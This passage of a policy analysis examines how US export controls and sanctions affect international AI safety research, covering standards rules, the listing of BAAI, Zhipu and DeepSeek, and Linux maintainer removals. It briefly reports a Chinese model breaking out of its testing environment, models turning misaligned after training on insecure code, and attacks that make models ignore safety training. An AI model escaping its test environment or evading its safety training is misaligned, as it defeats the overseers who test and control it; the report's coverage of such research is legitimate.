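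The restriction caused an outcry in China, where the state newspaper China Daily reported widespread protests from academics about the politicisation of science. Some of the country's leading scientists took part, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees in peer review process*. The IEEE asked the Commerce Department for clarification, and officials told it that export controls did not apply to its publishing. It lifted the restriction on 2 June, eleven days after its first statement. The IEEE said it had only wanted to protect its volunteers from legal risk.

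The EAR's exemption for material sent to journal reviewers already applied, so the Commerce Department did not have to change any rule, and the IEEE had restricted more than the law required. The protests may have led the IEEE to ask the department sooner, but they would probably have achieved much less if the law had forbidden the reviews.

IEEE's revised guidance (2019) allows employees of any listed party, and people directly funded by one, to review, edit, publish, speak at open conferences and sit on the committees that run the institute's societies. This is more precise than the affiliation clause in the current NeurIPS policy. But the guidance allows technical discussion by email only on mailing lists that are open or have a public archive, and it leaves private conversations to each person's own lawyer. A Huawei engineer could therefore referee an American's paper, but the two would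 need legal advice before discussing unpublished results privately.

### Standards work with listed companies

Technical standards are agreed specifications that let phones, network equipment and other products from different companies work together. Engineers from rival companies draft them jointly and often explain unpublished technology to one another. Once Huawei was on the Entity List, an American engineer who explained such technology in front of Huawei's staff might need an export licence.

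BIS responded quickly at first, granting a temporary licence on 22 May 2019 for the participation needed to develop 5G standards. In August it issued an advisory opinion on which disclosures at standards meetings counted as published information and so fell outside the controls. Companies kept asking what they could share, and in June 2020 BIS replaced the opinion with a rule, which it later rewrote twice.

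| Rule | Who may receive the information | What may be shared | For what purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates | Less sensitive technology | Developing or revising a standard in a recognised type of standards organisation |
| September 2022 | Any party listed under section 744.11 of the EAR, the provision used for most entries | Less sensitive technology and software, plus specified encryption items | Standards-related activity, if the standard is meant for publication |
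| July 2024 | All parties restricted under part 744 of the EAR, including military end users | Same as in 2022 | Standards-related activity for a standard that is published or meant for publication |

"Less sensitive" here means items designated EAR99, which are subject to the EAR but are not on the Commerce Department's control list, and items that the list controls only for anti-terrorism reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release of "Technology" to Certain Entities on the Entity List* (2020) took its definitions of a standard and a standards organisation from a White House circular. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Announces New Rule Targeting Huawei to Facilitate U.S. Technology Standards Development* (2020) adds that companies could disclose technology only for standards work, not for commercial purposes.

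The 2020 rule helped less than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had intended. American companies told the agency that the rule's definitions were "chilling" their participation. BIS (2024) acknowledged that US companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies, partly because listed parties other than Huawei were present. Standards bodies had also begun to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

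The 2022 rule extended the permission to other listed companies, but it had a similar gap, because BIS had listed more than 400 entities since June 2020 under provisions the rule did not cover. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting where a listed party might be present. Another commenter said companies had to continually monitor a standards body's membership in case a party on some other restricted list had joined.

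In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security stopped specifying which listed parties could attend standards meetings and instead removed permitted categories of information from the scope of the Export Administration Regulations when released for a "standards-related activity". The term covers developing, revising, interpreting and applying a standard, as well as checking whether a product meets it (conformity assessment). Standards bodies may charge for their standards or restrict them to members, as long as any interested member of the public can pay and join.

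BIS justified the change by arguing that if American companies stayed away, other countries would write the standards and US manufacturers would have to redesign their products to meet them. It judged that the security threat from giving up US participation "far outweighs the risks" of releasing low-level technology to listed parties. Some companies and standards bodies also warned about security flaws, and one argued that listed companies, if shut out, might develop rival standards and keep the vulnerabilities they discovered to themselves.

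BIS did not report how many companies withdrew or how many meetings moved abroad. It relied heavily on comments from industry, and companies that want looser rules have a reason to emphasise the harm. It received only nine relevant comments on the 2022 rule. Still, an agency has little to gain from admitting that its own controls damaged the interests they were meant to protect, so its account is fairly good evidence that some companies held back, though much weaker evidence of how much standards work suffered.

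### How long the remedies took and why they worked

The IEEE resolved the Huawei problem in 11 days. Publishers waited six months after OFAC's ruling for a partial answer and more than 14 months for the general licence. A temporary licence covered 5G standards work within a week of Huawei's listing, but BIS took 13 months to issue the first standards rule and another four years to close the gaps in it.

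The IEEE got its clarification quickly because the law already allowed the reviews. A clarification could not solve the publishers' whole problem, because OFAC maintained that co-authorship was illegal. The publishers needed a licence to collaborate with authors in embargoed countries, and they probably had to sue to get it. The standards rules took the longest because BIS had to decide how much controlled information to release, and to whom.

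Asking officials whether an activity is allowed can also lead them to prohibit it. The IEEE received a permissive answer in 2019, but its earlier questions had led to the ruling against editing. Almost all science publishers refused to apply for editing licences in 2003 and 2004. The American Chemical Society's head of publications called the requirement prior restraint, meaning a government demand for approval before publication. The risk of prompting a prohibition complicates Yasser Roudi's reasonable suggestion that conference organisers should tell authors whether they have sought an exemption. A conference that asks OFAC about peer review might receive clear permission, or it might receive a prohibition that other conferences then feel obliged to follow.

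Informal answers are also easy to withdraw. BIS removed its August 2019 advisory opinion from its website after ten months. A broader permission replaced it, but an organisation that had built its procedures around the opinion would have had to revise them. A published rule is harder to change and protects everyone who meets its conditions. OFAC's letter of April 2004, by contrast, described only the IEEE's practices. An OFAC official said similar publishers could rely on it too, but the publishers' lawyers were not convinced.

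### Applying the standards exemption to AI safety tests

Suppose an American AI laboratory and a Chinese company on the Entity List want to test whether their models resist a new attack that gets models to ignore their safety training. The American laboratory has a working version that it does not intend to publish. The fundamental research exclusion does not cover withheld results, so sharing the attack with the Chinese company might require a licence.

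The 2024 standards rule, by contrast, requires the standard to be published or meant for publication, but not the technical details that people exchange while working on it. The comments on the earlier rule included a description of "plugfests", private events where competitors connect unreleased products and share just enough information to make them work together. BIS agreed with most of the comments in that group but did not mention plugfests in its response. If the two laboratories were developing or applying a published test for resistance to such attacks, the American one could argue that it was releasing its attack for a standards-related activity.

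The laboratories would need a standard, which BIS defines as a document that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics "for common and repeated use". A published testing procedure that many laboratories follow could meet this definition. A single joint exercise to look for dangerous behaviour probably would not, even if it were more urgent. The American laboratory would also have to classify everything it shared, including the attack, the testing software and any unpublished model weights. The exemption would not cover items that the control list restricts for national security reasons, except for the specified encryption items.

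The exemption also changes only the Commerce Department's rules. If the Chinese partner were on the SDN list, the American laboratory would still need OFAC's permission. The 2004 publishing licence would be a poor model for that permission because it excludes software development, a large part of testing an AI model.

The best argument for a broader exemption comes from the comments about security flaws. A listed laboratory may discover a weakness in many companies' models, and the other companies would benefit from hearing about it early. But a working attack is more dangerous to share than the details needed to make two products compatible, because the recipient could use it against models already in public use. BIS accepted the risk in standards work partly because the information was low-level and partly because it expected American companies to gain influence and sales. It has not made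 the same judgement about safety testing, where the main benefit would be finding dangerous behaviour sooner.

An exemption written for safety testing could replace the requirement for a standard with other limits. It might allow laboratories to exchange attacks and test results if they publish their general method and findings within a fixed period, while keeping the working attack confidential. Model weights and training methods could remain under the ordinary controls. The history of the standards rules suggests that the exemption should cover every listed party from the start. If it covered only one named Chinese laboratory, American researchers would still have to check whether other participants were listed, as companies did after the Huawei rule of 2020.

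## The listing of BAAI and Zhipu and the deferred listing of DeepSeek

In 2025 BIS added two Chinese organisations that have made public commitments or claims about AI safety to the Entity List. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, develops the GLM family of language models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a research institute founded in 2018, publishes its models openly. A government committee reportedly approved listing a third developer, DeepSeek, that same year, but BIS has not published the decision. These cases concern AI safety more directly than the disputes over publishing and technical standards did, but most of what is known about their effect on joint safety work comes from statements by Zhipu and BAAI themselves.

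### The official reasons and the replies

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Zhipu and nine related companies on 16 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. BIS said the companies advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research", but it named no military customer, contract or project.

BAAI followed on 25 March, under the Trump administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accused BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology of acquiring, or trying to acquire, American items in support of China's military modernisation, and of developing large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes". The accusation covers both organisations together, so it is unclear whether BAAI is supposed to have built the models, the chips or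 both. The two have offices on the same floor of the same building, which may be why officials treated them together. The Commerce Department's press announcement, which Silicon UK reproduced, was vaguer. It described 12 organisations, including BAAI, as working for Chinese customers with close ties to the military-industrial complex.

The two explanations could affect research partners differently. An American group worried about the charge against BAAI can avoid supplying it with hardware. The charge against Zhipu is about AI research itself, so a joint paper might look like a contribution to the work the government objects to, even though the export rules don't restrict the paper.

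By law the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that an organisation has acted against US interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It does not have to publish those facts, and BIS can add a name without notice or public comment. BIS published no evidence with its explanation in either case.

Zhipu replied on 15 January, before the listing took effect. In a statement that Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI* translates in full, the company said the decision lacked a factual basis and would not materially affect its business, because it already had all the core technology it needed. It also promised to keep taking part in global AI development under "the highest safety standards".

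BAAI objected more strongly, calling itself a private non-profit institution and saying it was shocked by a "wrong decision without any factual basis", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It also pointed to the roughly 200 models and nearly 100 datasets it had openly published, according to Cheng (2025) in the state-run China Daily's *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*.

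This doesn't really answer the accusation, because a non-profit can do defence work, and an institute that publishes 200 models could still have built another for the armed forces. But the charge was general, so BAAI could offer little more than a general denial. Outsiders have almost no evidence for judging which side is right.

Both entries require a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and applications face the usual presumption of denial. BAAI's entry also carries a "footnote 4" designation. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that this designation extends the controls to many foreign-made goods that contain or depend on American technology. A university in Europe or Asia that gave BAAI computing equipment might therefore need an American licence. Geopolitechs reports that Zhipu received the same designation,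 but BIS's published entries for Zhipu do not include it. A foreign partner who relied on the newsletter could turn down dealings with Zhipu that need no American licence.

### How a name gets on the list and how it comes off

Any department on the committee can propose a name. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the members have 30 days to vote after the chair circulates the proposal, unless they all agree to wait. Adding a name requires a majority vote, while removing one requires a unanimous vote. The Treasury takes part only in some cases. When it doesn't, three of the other four departments can add an organisation to the list, and any one of the four can block its removal.

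An outvoted department can appeal to two higher interagency bodies and finally to the president. The higher bodies do not need to be unanimous, so a removal can succeed over one department's objection if another department appeals. The listed organisation can only send the chair a written request with its reasons, and it cannot appeal the committee's answer through BIS's ordinary appeals procedure.

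Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) reported that BAAI has publicly urged BIS to remove it, but a public appeal does not start the removal procedure. BAAI would have to submit a written request, and without knowing the evidence it would have to guess what to rebut. For instance, it could describe its funding and customers but fail to address the purchase or project that had persuaded the committee.

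The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does remove entities from the list. In November 2025 it removed several after reviewing additional information and deciding that they posed no significant risk. In the document that listed Zhipu, BIS also removed three Indian nuclear organisations, including the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, after the committee had reviewed information submitted under the procedure for removal requests. BIS said their removal would help by "reducing barriers to advance energy cooperation, including joint research and development".

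The Indian case is from another field, but it is useful evidence because BIS was describing its own list. The agency accepted that listing a research organisation creates a barrier to joint research. It removed that barrier when cooperation served American policy, and said the removal supported the general direction of the US–India partnership. BAAI and Zhipu can't count on similar treatment while US relations with China are poor, however convincing their evidence is.

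The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed nine of Zhipu's related companies by name, but a company that Zhipu has founded since then is not automatically covered. That could change, because BIS has suspended its 2025 rule extending the controls to affiliates of listed parties only until 10 January 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rules could therefore change a few months into a safety group's two-year project with a newly founded Zhipu company.

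### Safety commitments and what partners may still do

Zhipu made its clearest public commitment on safety in May 2024, eight months before its listing. At the AI summit in Seoul, it and 15 other leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises about managing severe risks from their most capable models. Geopolitechs describes it as the first Chinese company to sign them publicly. This made Zhipu a natural partner for Western developers who wanted to compare safety practices with a Chinese one. However, the signature is weak evidence of how carefully Zhipu tests its models. It is also compatible with the American accusation, since a company could manage the risks of its public models responsibly and do military work as well.

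BAAI claims it has actively engaged in international dialogues on AI safety. Cheng reports this claim but does not name the dialogues or the other participants. If it is accurate, BAAI's main contribution may be giving scientists from different countries a place to meet. This is harder to measure than a series of papers and perhaps easier to lose, because a speaker can decline an invitation without giving a reason.

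Neither listing makes it illegal to meet, publish or test models together. The table shows how the export rules described earlier apply to some likely forms of safety work with the two organisations. It leaves out other laws and university policies, which may be stricter.

| Activity with BAAI or Zhipu | Position under the Entity List |
|---|---|
| Testing a model that either has published | No licence needed, because nothing goes to the listed party |
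| Writing a safety paper together for open publication, using no controlled inputs | No licence needed |
| Presenting publishable research at an open BAAI conference | Generally no licence needed |
| Privately sending details of a flaw that nobody intends to publish | May need a licence if the details include technology or software subject to the EAR |
| Lending computers for joint experiments | Licence needed, and BIS will probably refuse it |

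The situation in the fourth row is probably the most awkward for safety researchers. Suppose an American team tests one of Zhipu's published models and finds a way to make it give dangerous instructions. The team can publish the method, but potential attackers would then learn of it at the same time as Zhipu. If the team prefers to warn Zhipu privately, it may need to consult a lawyer first. A plain description of the model's bad behaviour may well contain nothing that the EAR controls, but working attack software is more likely to.

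How much safety work has stopped is not known. In statements made within a day or so of the listings, both organisations promised to carry on, and neither named a project that had ended or a partner who had withdrawn. Those statements came too early to show a slow effect. A researcher with a half-written joint paper in January 2025 might well have finished it and then not started another. Zhipu also had a commercial reason to sound untroubled, since customers and investors were reading. BAAI wanted the decision reversed, so it had a reason to stress the harm. Chen's *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI* quotes BAAI's claim that the listing had "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI", but BAAI said this before much could have happened.

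The day after Zhipu's listing took effect, the regulatory news service MLex predicted in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) that the listing would probably hurt business confidence and international cooperation. The article linked the listing to Zhipu's closeness to the Chinese government. It made no separate prediction about safety research.

Nobody appears to have counted either organisation's joint safety papers before and after 2025, though this would not be difficult, since papers give their authors' affiliations. Comparing the programme of BAAI's annual conference in June 2024, nine months before the listing, with those for 2025 and 2026 could also show whether fewer speakers came from American institutions. It would not show why. Researchers would have to ask speakers who stayed away about visas, travel money and their employers' advice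 as well as the list.

### The security case for listing

American officials had a serious argument for both decisions. A language model that helps a company analyse documents and write software can do the same for an army. Its developer needs large numbers of advanced chips, and many of the best chips depend on American technology. When BIS listed BAAI, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government would not let adversaries use American technology "to bolster their own militaries". BIS named 80 organisations in that round, and many of the others had alleged links to hypersonic weapons, ballistic missiles or unsafeguarded nuclear work.

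The standard of proof is low because the listings aim to prevent harm. If the committee waited until it could prove military use in public, the chips would often have arrived already. Publishing its evidence could reveal how American agencies obtained it. A listing also informs people who cannot investigate a Chinese partner themselves, including academics who might not want to help a laboratory that works for the military.

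An academic at an American university cannot tell from the one-sentence explanation of BAAI's listing whether the alleged defence work involved the whole institute or one team, or whether a prospective co-author had anything to do with it. The cautious response is therefore to avoid working with anyone there.

The security case is also much stronger for chips than for published safety research. Joint safety work carries some risk, because people who learn to find a model's dangerous abilities may also learn to strengthen them. Yet the government has chosen to leave open research outside the controls, whoever the partner is. Officials who wanted the listings to end joint safety papers could have tried to change that rule, but they haven't. Joint work could also help users far outside China if it finds and fixes flaws in BAAI's models, which BAAI says people have downloaded about 600 million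 times.

### DeepSeek's approved but unpublished listing

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, became famous in January 2025 with a chatbot that matched American rivals at a fraction of their reported cost. A senior State Department official later told Reuters that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted American chips through shell companies in South-east Asia. Anthropic and OpenAI have separately accused it of extracting capabilities from their models.

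*US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times in June, disclosed that the committee had approved DeepSeek for the Entity List in 2025. BIS had not published that decision or those on more than 100 other companies. Several people familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had been avoiding adding Chinese companies to the list since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. BIS did not directly answer questions about the delay.

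Reuters' sources for the approval were all anonymous, but a later dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, makes their account more believable. Megaspeed is under investigation for allegedly passing Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that several departments had wanted the company listed for months, "but Commerce has the pen" (Townhall, *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist*, 2026). The committee's procedure allows this kind of delay because it sets a deadline for the vote but none for BIS to publish the change once a final decision has cleared it.

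DeepSeek was still unlisted after November 23, when BIS published its first additions since October 2025. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which called the listing erroneous. According to Eastland and Diaz's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, BIS justified all seven listings by citing a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips.

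Critics of the delay say it harms American security. Philip Luck, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Reuters that American technology was probably reaching adversaries as a result. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, thought trade policy was overshadowing a critical security tool. In contrast, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) urged Washington to stop politicising trade and technology.

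The delay also makes the public list a poor guide for researchers. If Reuters is right, DeepSeek is missing because of trade diplomacy, and its absence does not mean that officials cleared it. A university compliance office that read the June report might reasonably consider treating DeepSeek as listed already, but it would be over-complying with a decision that has no legal effect yet. An office that instead approved a long project involving controlled software would risk having to stop it on the day BIS published the name.

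### What a comparison with DeepSeek could show

As a comparison case, DeepSeek has an advantage over an ordinary unlisted institution, which officials may have trusted more from the start. The same committee apparently judged that all three organisations belonged on the list, but BIS then published only the names of Zhipu and BAAI. Open joint papers are lawful with all three. If Americans stopped writing papers with Zhipu and BAAI but not with DeepSeek, the export rules on those papers could not explain the difference, and a chilling effect of the published listing would be a plausible explanation.

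As a hypothetical example, suppose Zhipu and DeepSeek each had 40 papers with American co-authors in the year before January 2025, and that in the following year Zhipu had 28, a fall of 30%, and DeepSeek had 36, a fall of 10%. If Zhipu's count would also have fallen to 36 without the listing, then the listing reduced it by eight papers. But a single American professor who wrote five papers a year with Zhipu and then changed jobs would account for more than half of that gap. Adding BAAI to the comparison would help only a little, because its count could also change for reasons unrelated to the listing.

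The assumption that Zhipu would have followed DeepSeek is also doubtful. DeepSeek became world-famous in the same month that BIS listed Zhipu, and its fame probably attracted some collaborators and frightened off others. BAAI is a research institute, and academic partnerships are likely to matter more to it than to a start-up. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a Department of Homeland Security order had already excluded DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies' systems. An American researcher might have avoided DeepSeek for that reason alone, in which case the comparison would understate the Entity List's effect on Zhipu and BAAI.

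The period for a clean comparison is short. It ends in June 2026, when Reuters made public that the committee had approved DeepSeek's listing. Partners may have started to treat DeepSeek as a listed company since then, so papers begun after the report belong in a separate count.

The other approved companies could eventually provide a better test. Reuters' sources said at least 75 Chinese organisations in chipmaking and AI modelling had gone through the committee and were waiting for publication. If BIS releases the names with the dates of approval, researchers could compare the companies it listed promptly with those it held back. They would need to be careful, because BIS may have held back the companies that mattered most to Beijing. Many of the companies make chips or chipmaking equipment and probably write few papers with Americans, so very few might be useful for studying the effect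 on AI safety research.

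## Linux maintainers, Chinese open-weight models and shared code

Programmers from many countries and companies write the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and maintainers decide which of their changes to accept. In October 2024 the project removed several Russian maintainers because of US sanctions. Three months later the Linux Foundation, the American non-profit that supports the project, published guidance on how sanctions apply to shared code. Much of the guidance also fits open-weight models, which people download, modify and pass on in similar ways.

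### The removals from the Linux kernel

On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior developers, deleted the Russian maintainers' entries from MAINTAINERS, the file listing who looks after which code. He cited "various compliance requirements" and wrote that the maintainers could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". Uytterhoeven (2024), in *MAINTAINERS*, objected that this was "very vague" and could allow abuse. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, backed the decision on 23 October, according to Tux Machines' *Linus Torvalds affirms expulsion of Russian maintainers* (2024).

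heise online's *Linux* puts the number removed at twelve, but The Insider's *11 Russians removed from Linux kernel software development project* names eleven people, and the file itself supports the lower figure. On the Linux news site LWN, kirr (2024), in *It was EVERYONE who have .ru in their domain to be removed*, searched the file before and after the change. All ten people with a Russian .ru email address had disappeared. The eleventh, Serge Semin, used a Gmail address.

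On 24 October, Bottomley (2024) explained the legal reason in *MAINTAINERS* by publishing the advice the project had received. Under this advice, nobody could be a maintainer if their employer was on the SDN list, subject to another OFAC sanctions programme, or owned or controlled by a listed company. The "sufficient documentation" was evidence that a person did not work for a listed organisation, and Linux Foundation lawyers would check it. The advice went further than OFAC's ownership rule because control by a listed company was enough to exclude an employer's staff.

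Bottomley (2024, *linux*) apologized to Semin and told him that his employer was on the list. Bottomley hoped the removals would satisfy the Treasury, so that the project would not also have to remove code people had already contributed.

The choice of the other ten looks much cruder. Four of them used free webmail or a personal domain, which doesn't show where they worked. The project may have had other information about them, but it removed every .ru address, which suggests that it chose people by email address and left them to prove that the sanctions did not affect them. At least one of the ten, Abylay Ospan, was back in the file by early November. In December, geert (2024, *Public statement from LF Legal etc.?*) was still waiting for a public legal statement, written rules and an apology to those the project had removed in error.

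An open-source developer told The Insider that the Russians mainly lost formal responsibility for their parts of the kernel and could still propose changes. The secrecy also upset people who were not on the list. A critic in *On Linux MAINTAINERS file removal of Russian developers* (2024) complained that one paraphrased paragraph of advice was no substitute for a thorough legal analysis.

In March 2025, developers of QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, made a similar decision and explained it better. They removed maintainers affiliated with the Russian company Yadro and the research institute ISPRAS to reduce the risk of "inadvertent non-compliance", and in QEMU's *MAINTAINERS* file they linked to the sanctions entry for each organisation. This left one component without a maintainer, waiting for a volunteer.

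OpenBMC, a project that writes firmware for managing servers, lost several contributors from one company in early 2022 when they lost access to GitHub. The project's members log in through GitHub to submit and review code. Williams (2024), in *Update on some maintainers / contributors*, assumed that GitHub had suspended them because their employer was on a US sanctions list. They were still locked out in October 2024, when the project removed them as maintainers and stopped accepting contributor agreements from listed organisations and their staff. It did not restrict its mailing list or chat server.

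### Using code and working on it together

The most important distinction in the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) is between receiving code and working on it with its author. According to the Foundation, OFAC appears to treat open-source code as informational material, so a project may receive existing code from an SDN. If an SDN's engineer sends an unrequested fix for a memory bug, the maintainers may assess, change and use it. They should not ask for new code. They also should not discuss the fix with the engineer, because helping to improve it could be a service to the SDN.

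This is awkward for programmers, who normally improve a patch by sending comments back and forth. It also looks stricter than OFAC's 2004 letter on peer review. Code review resembles peer review when the reviewer only comments and the contributor makes the changes, but the publishing licence issued later that year excluded software development, so the Foundation has some reason not to rely on the letter.

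Even an unrequested patch can be a problem if it mainly benefits the listed company. The Foundation gives the example of a driver that makes an SDN's own processor work with a project's software. Accepting the driver would probably be a problem even if it came from an outside developer paid by the SDN. Many projects also ask contributors to sign a licence agreement, and the Foundation says projects cannot sign one with an SDN.

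The Foundation acknowledges that OFAC has never clearly explained how sanctions apply to open source. Caution is understandable because people can be penalised for violations they did not know about. But the Foundation also warned developers not to overreact, and pointed out that a match in OFAC's search tool is not always an SDN. Fourteen months later, the NeurIPS organisers made the mistake of assuming that it was.

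### Open-weight models from a listed developer

Putting an open-weight model's developer on the Entity List creates doubt about most work with the model but doesn't change whether that work is legal. Putting the developer on the SDN list would make some of the work illegal. BAAI and Zhipu are on the Entity List, so the middle column of the table applies to them.

| Activity | Developer on the Entity List | Developer on the SDN list |
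|---|---|---|
| Downloading published weights | Lawful | Probably exempt under most programmes |
| Fine-tuning on one's own computers | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Reporting a flaw privately | Lawful unless the report contains controlled technology or software | May be a prohibited service |
| Accepting a patch | Lawful, but private discussion may need a licence | Probably lawful if unrequested and not discussed |
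| Hosting the model | Generally lawful | Probably prohibited if the developer has an account; less clear for someone else's copy |

The Linux Foundation's guidance does not mention model weights, but the exemption for informational materials probably covers downloading weights that are already finished and published. The model's licence could be a problem, because the Foundation warns against intellectual property agreements with SDNs. However, the Foundation thinks that receiving open-source code is exempt even though it also comes with a licence, so a standard public licence for a model is probably harmless. Downloading would be riskier if the developer required each user to accept individual terms first.

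Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A research group that does this on its own computers sends nothing to the developer. If the group instead pays to fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, it is buying a service, which sanctions law would generally forbid if the developer is an SDN. If the developer is on the Entity List, the group would have to check whether any code or technical data it uploads is subject to the EAR.

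Reporting a flaw is legally riskier under sanctions law than under export controls. The Foundation advises against helping a sanctioned contributor diagnose a problem, so even a plain-language warning could count as help with an SDN's product. A researcher could publish the finding but could not safely answer a sanctioned developer's questions about it.

A patch from a listed laboratory can create a problem specific to safety research. It might, for example, let a shared safety-testing tool run the laboratory's newest model. If the laboratory were an SDN, the patch would resemble the driver in the Foundation's example, because it would make the tool work with an SDN's product. The tool's maintainers would want the patch so they could find the model's flaws, but the guidance makes no exception for that purpose. They could write the code themselves without the laboratory's help, which would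 be legally safer but slower.

A site that hosts a model has a continuing relationship with the developer, who needs an account and uploads new versions. The Entity List does not generally forbid storing a published file, whereas providing an account to an SDN looks much more like a prohibited service. A host's decision can also affect other projects. In the OpenBMC case, people who lost one account could no longer take part in a separate project that depended on it. If a model-hosting site suspended a listed laboratory, researchers could lose access to its new models and, unless someone else had kept copies, to its old versions and documentation.

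### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The difference between the lists could soon matter in practice. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reported in July that US officials were considering sanctions and trade restrictions against Chinese developers, whom they accused of improper distillation, or training on the outputs of American models without permission. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations and threatened countermeasures.

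Some officials reportedly wanted to limit use of the models themselves. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese developers' software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), which cites Axios. Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, the model-hosting site Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, responded on 24 July 2026 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

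The signatories did not mention China. They argued that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let many researchers examine a model's behaviour and find its weaknesses. They accepted that nobody can recall weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but opposed prohibition in response. They described distillation as a normal technique, but wanted targeted legal measures against unlawful extraction from closed models.

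By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included OpenAI and Google, as well as EleutherAI and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Many of the signatories had a commercial interest in cheap models. In Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said a ban would "create an awful precedent" and welcomed the pressure Chinese models put on prices.

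Anthropic, which sells closed models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought banning American businesses from using open-weight models would do little for security, because legitimate businesses are not the likely misusers. He admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his aim. He supported stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

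Amodei and the signatories both opposed a blanket ban and favoured targeted measures on distillation. They disagreed about whether openness makes dangerous models safer. The signatories expected defenders to benefit from wide access. Amodei thought attackers might gain more, especially in biology, where a model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence takes years. He wanted models tested before release to settle the question.

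The two positions would affect research differently. If a testing body could block the release of a dangerous model, independent researchers might never get to study it, even though they might be best placed to find a defence. If the developer released the model, nobody could withdraw it once it became clear that no defence worked. Neither side provided data on how much safety research depends on open release, so their statements are better evidence of what companies want than of what researchers would lose.

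Washington did not adopt a blanket ban. In mid-October, Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, and that it preferred technical defences, support for American models and bans on government purchases.

The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in June 2025, would require a federal council to publish a list of AI systems from countries such as China, and would generally bar federal agencies from using them. It would allow exceptions for purposes including research. The list would place no direct duty on universities, but a compliance office might apply it to all computers bought with federal grants, or to every project with a federal partner.

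A list of models would also have to account for models derived from the ones it names. Someone can fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and publish it, and someone else can then build on that version. A researcher using the result might not know where it came from. In a joint report on 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. The committee compared the models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which American carriers kept buying after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and it worked.

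### What safety researchers use Chinese models for

Some safety research studies the Chinese models themselves, so researchers cannot use American models instead. The US standards agency, NIST, has tested DeepSeek's models for security weaknesses. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that it could break out of its testing environment.

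In other experiments, a Chinese model is a convenient subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained several models to write insecure code and found that they began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Alibaba's Qwen was one of the models that showed the strongest effect. Anyone with enough computing power can download that model, repeat the experiment and look inside it for the cause. A researcher starting a new project could use an American model instead, but would need the same Qwen model to check this result.

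American substitutes exist, but they may not be good enough for every purpose. The ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models, wrote in November 2025 that about 20 laboratories each in the United States and China released high-quality models, but that many of the American models were smaller and had more restrictive licences. It called the Allen Institute's Olmo models fully open but mostly small. Small models are adequate for much research on how models work internally, but less useful for studying dangers that appear only in highly capable ones. The campaign has a reason to stress the gap, but the House report, which had a different purpose, also concluded that the United States had no open-weight alternative that could match the Chinese models' price and performance.

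Download figures give only a rough idea of this dependence. Ding and Anderson report that Qwen has ranked among the world's most downloaded open-weight model families. But download counts include businesses and hobbyists as well as safety researchers, and a single automated system can download a model many times. A better method would be to sample safety papers and record which models each one used and whether an American model could have served instead. Counting every paper that mentions Qwen would overstate the dependence, since many compare it with several other models.

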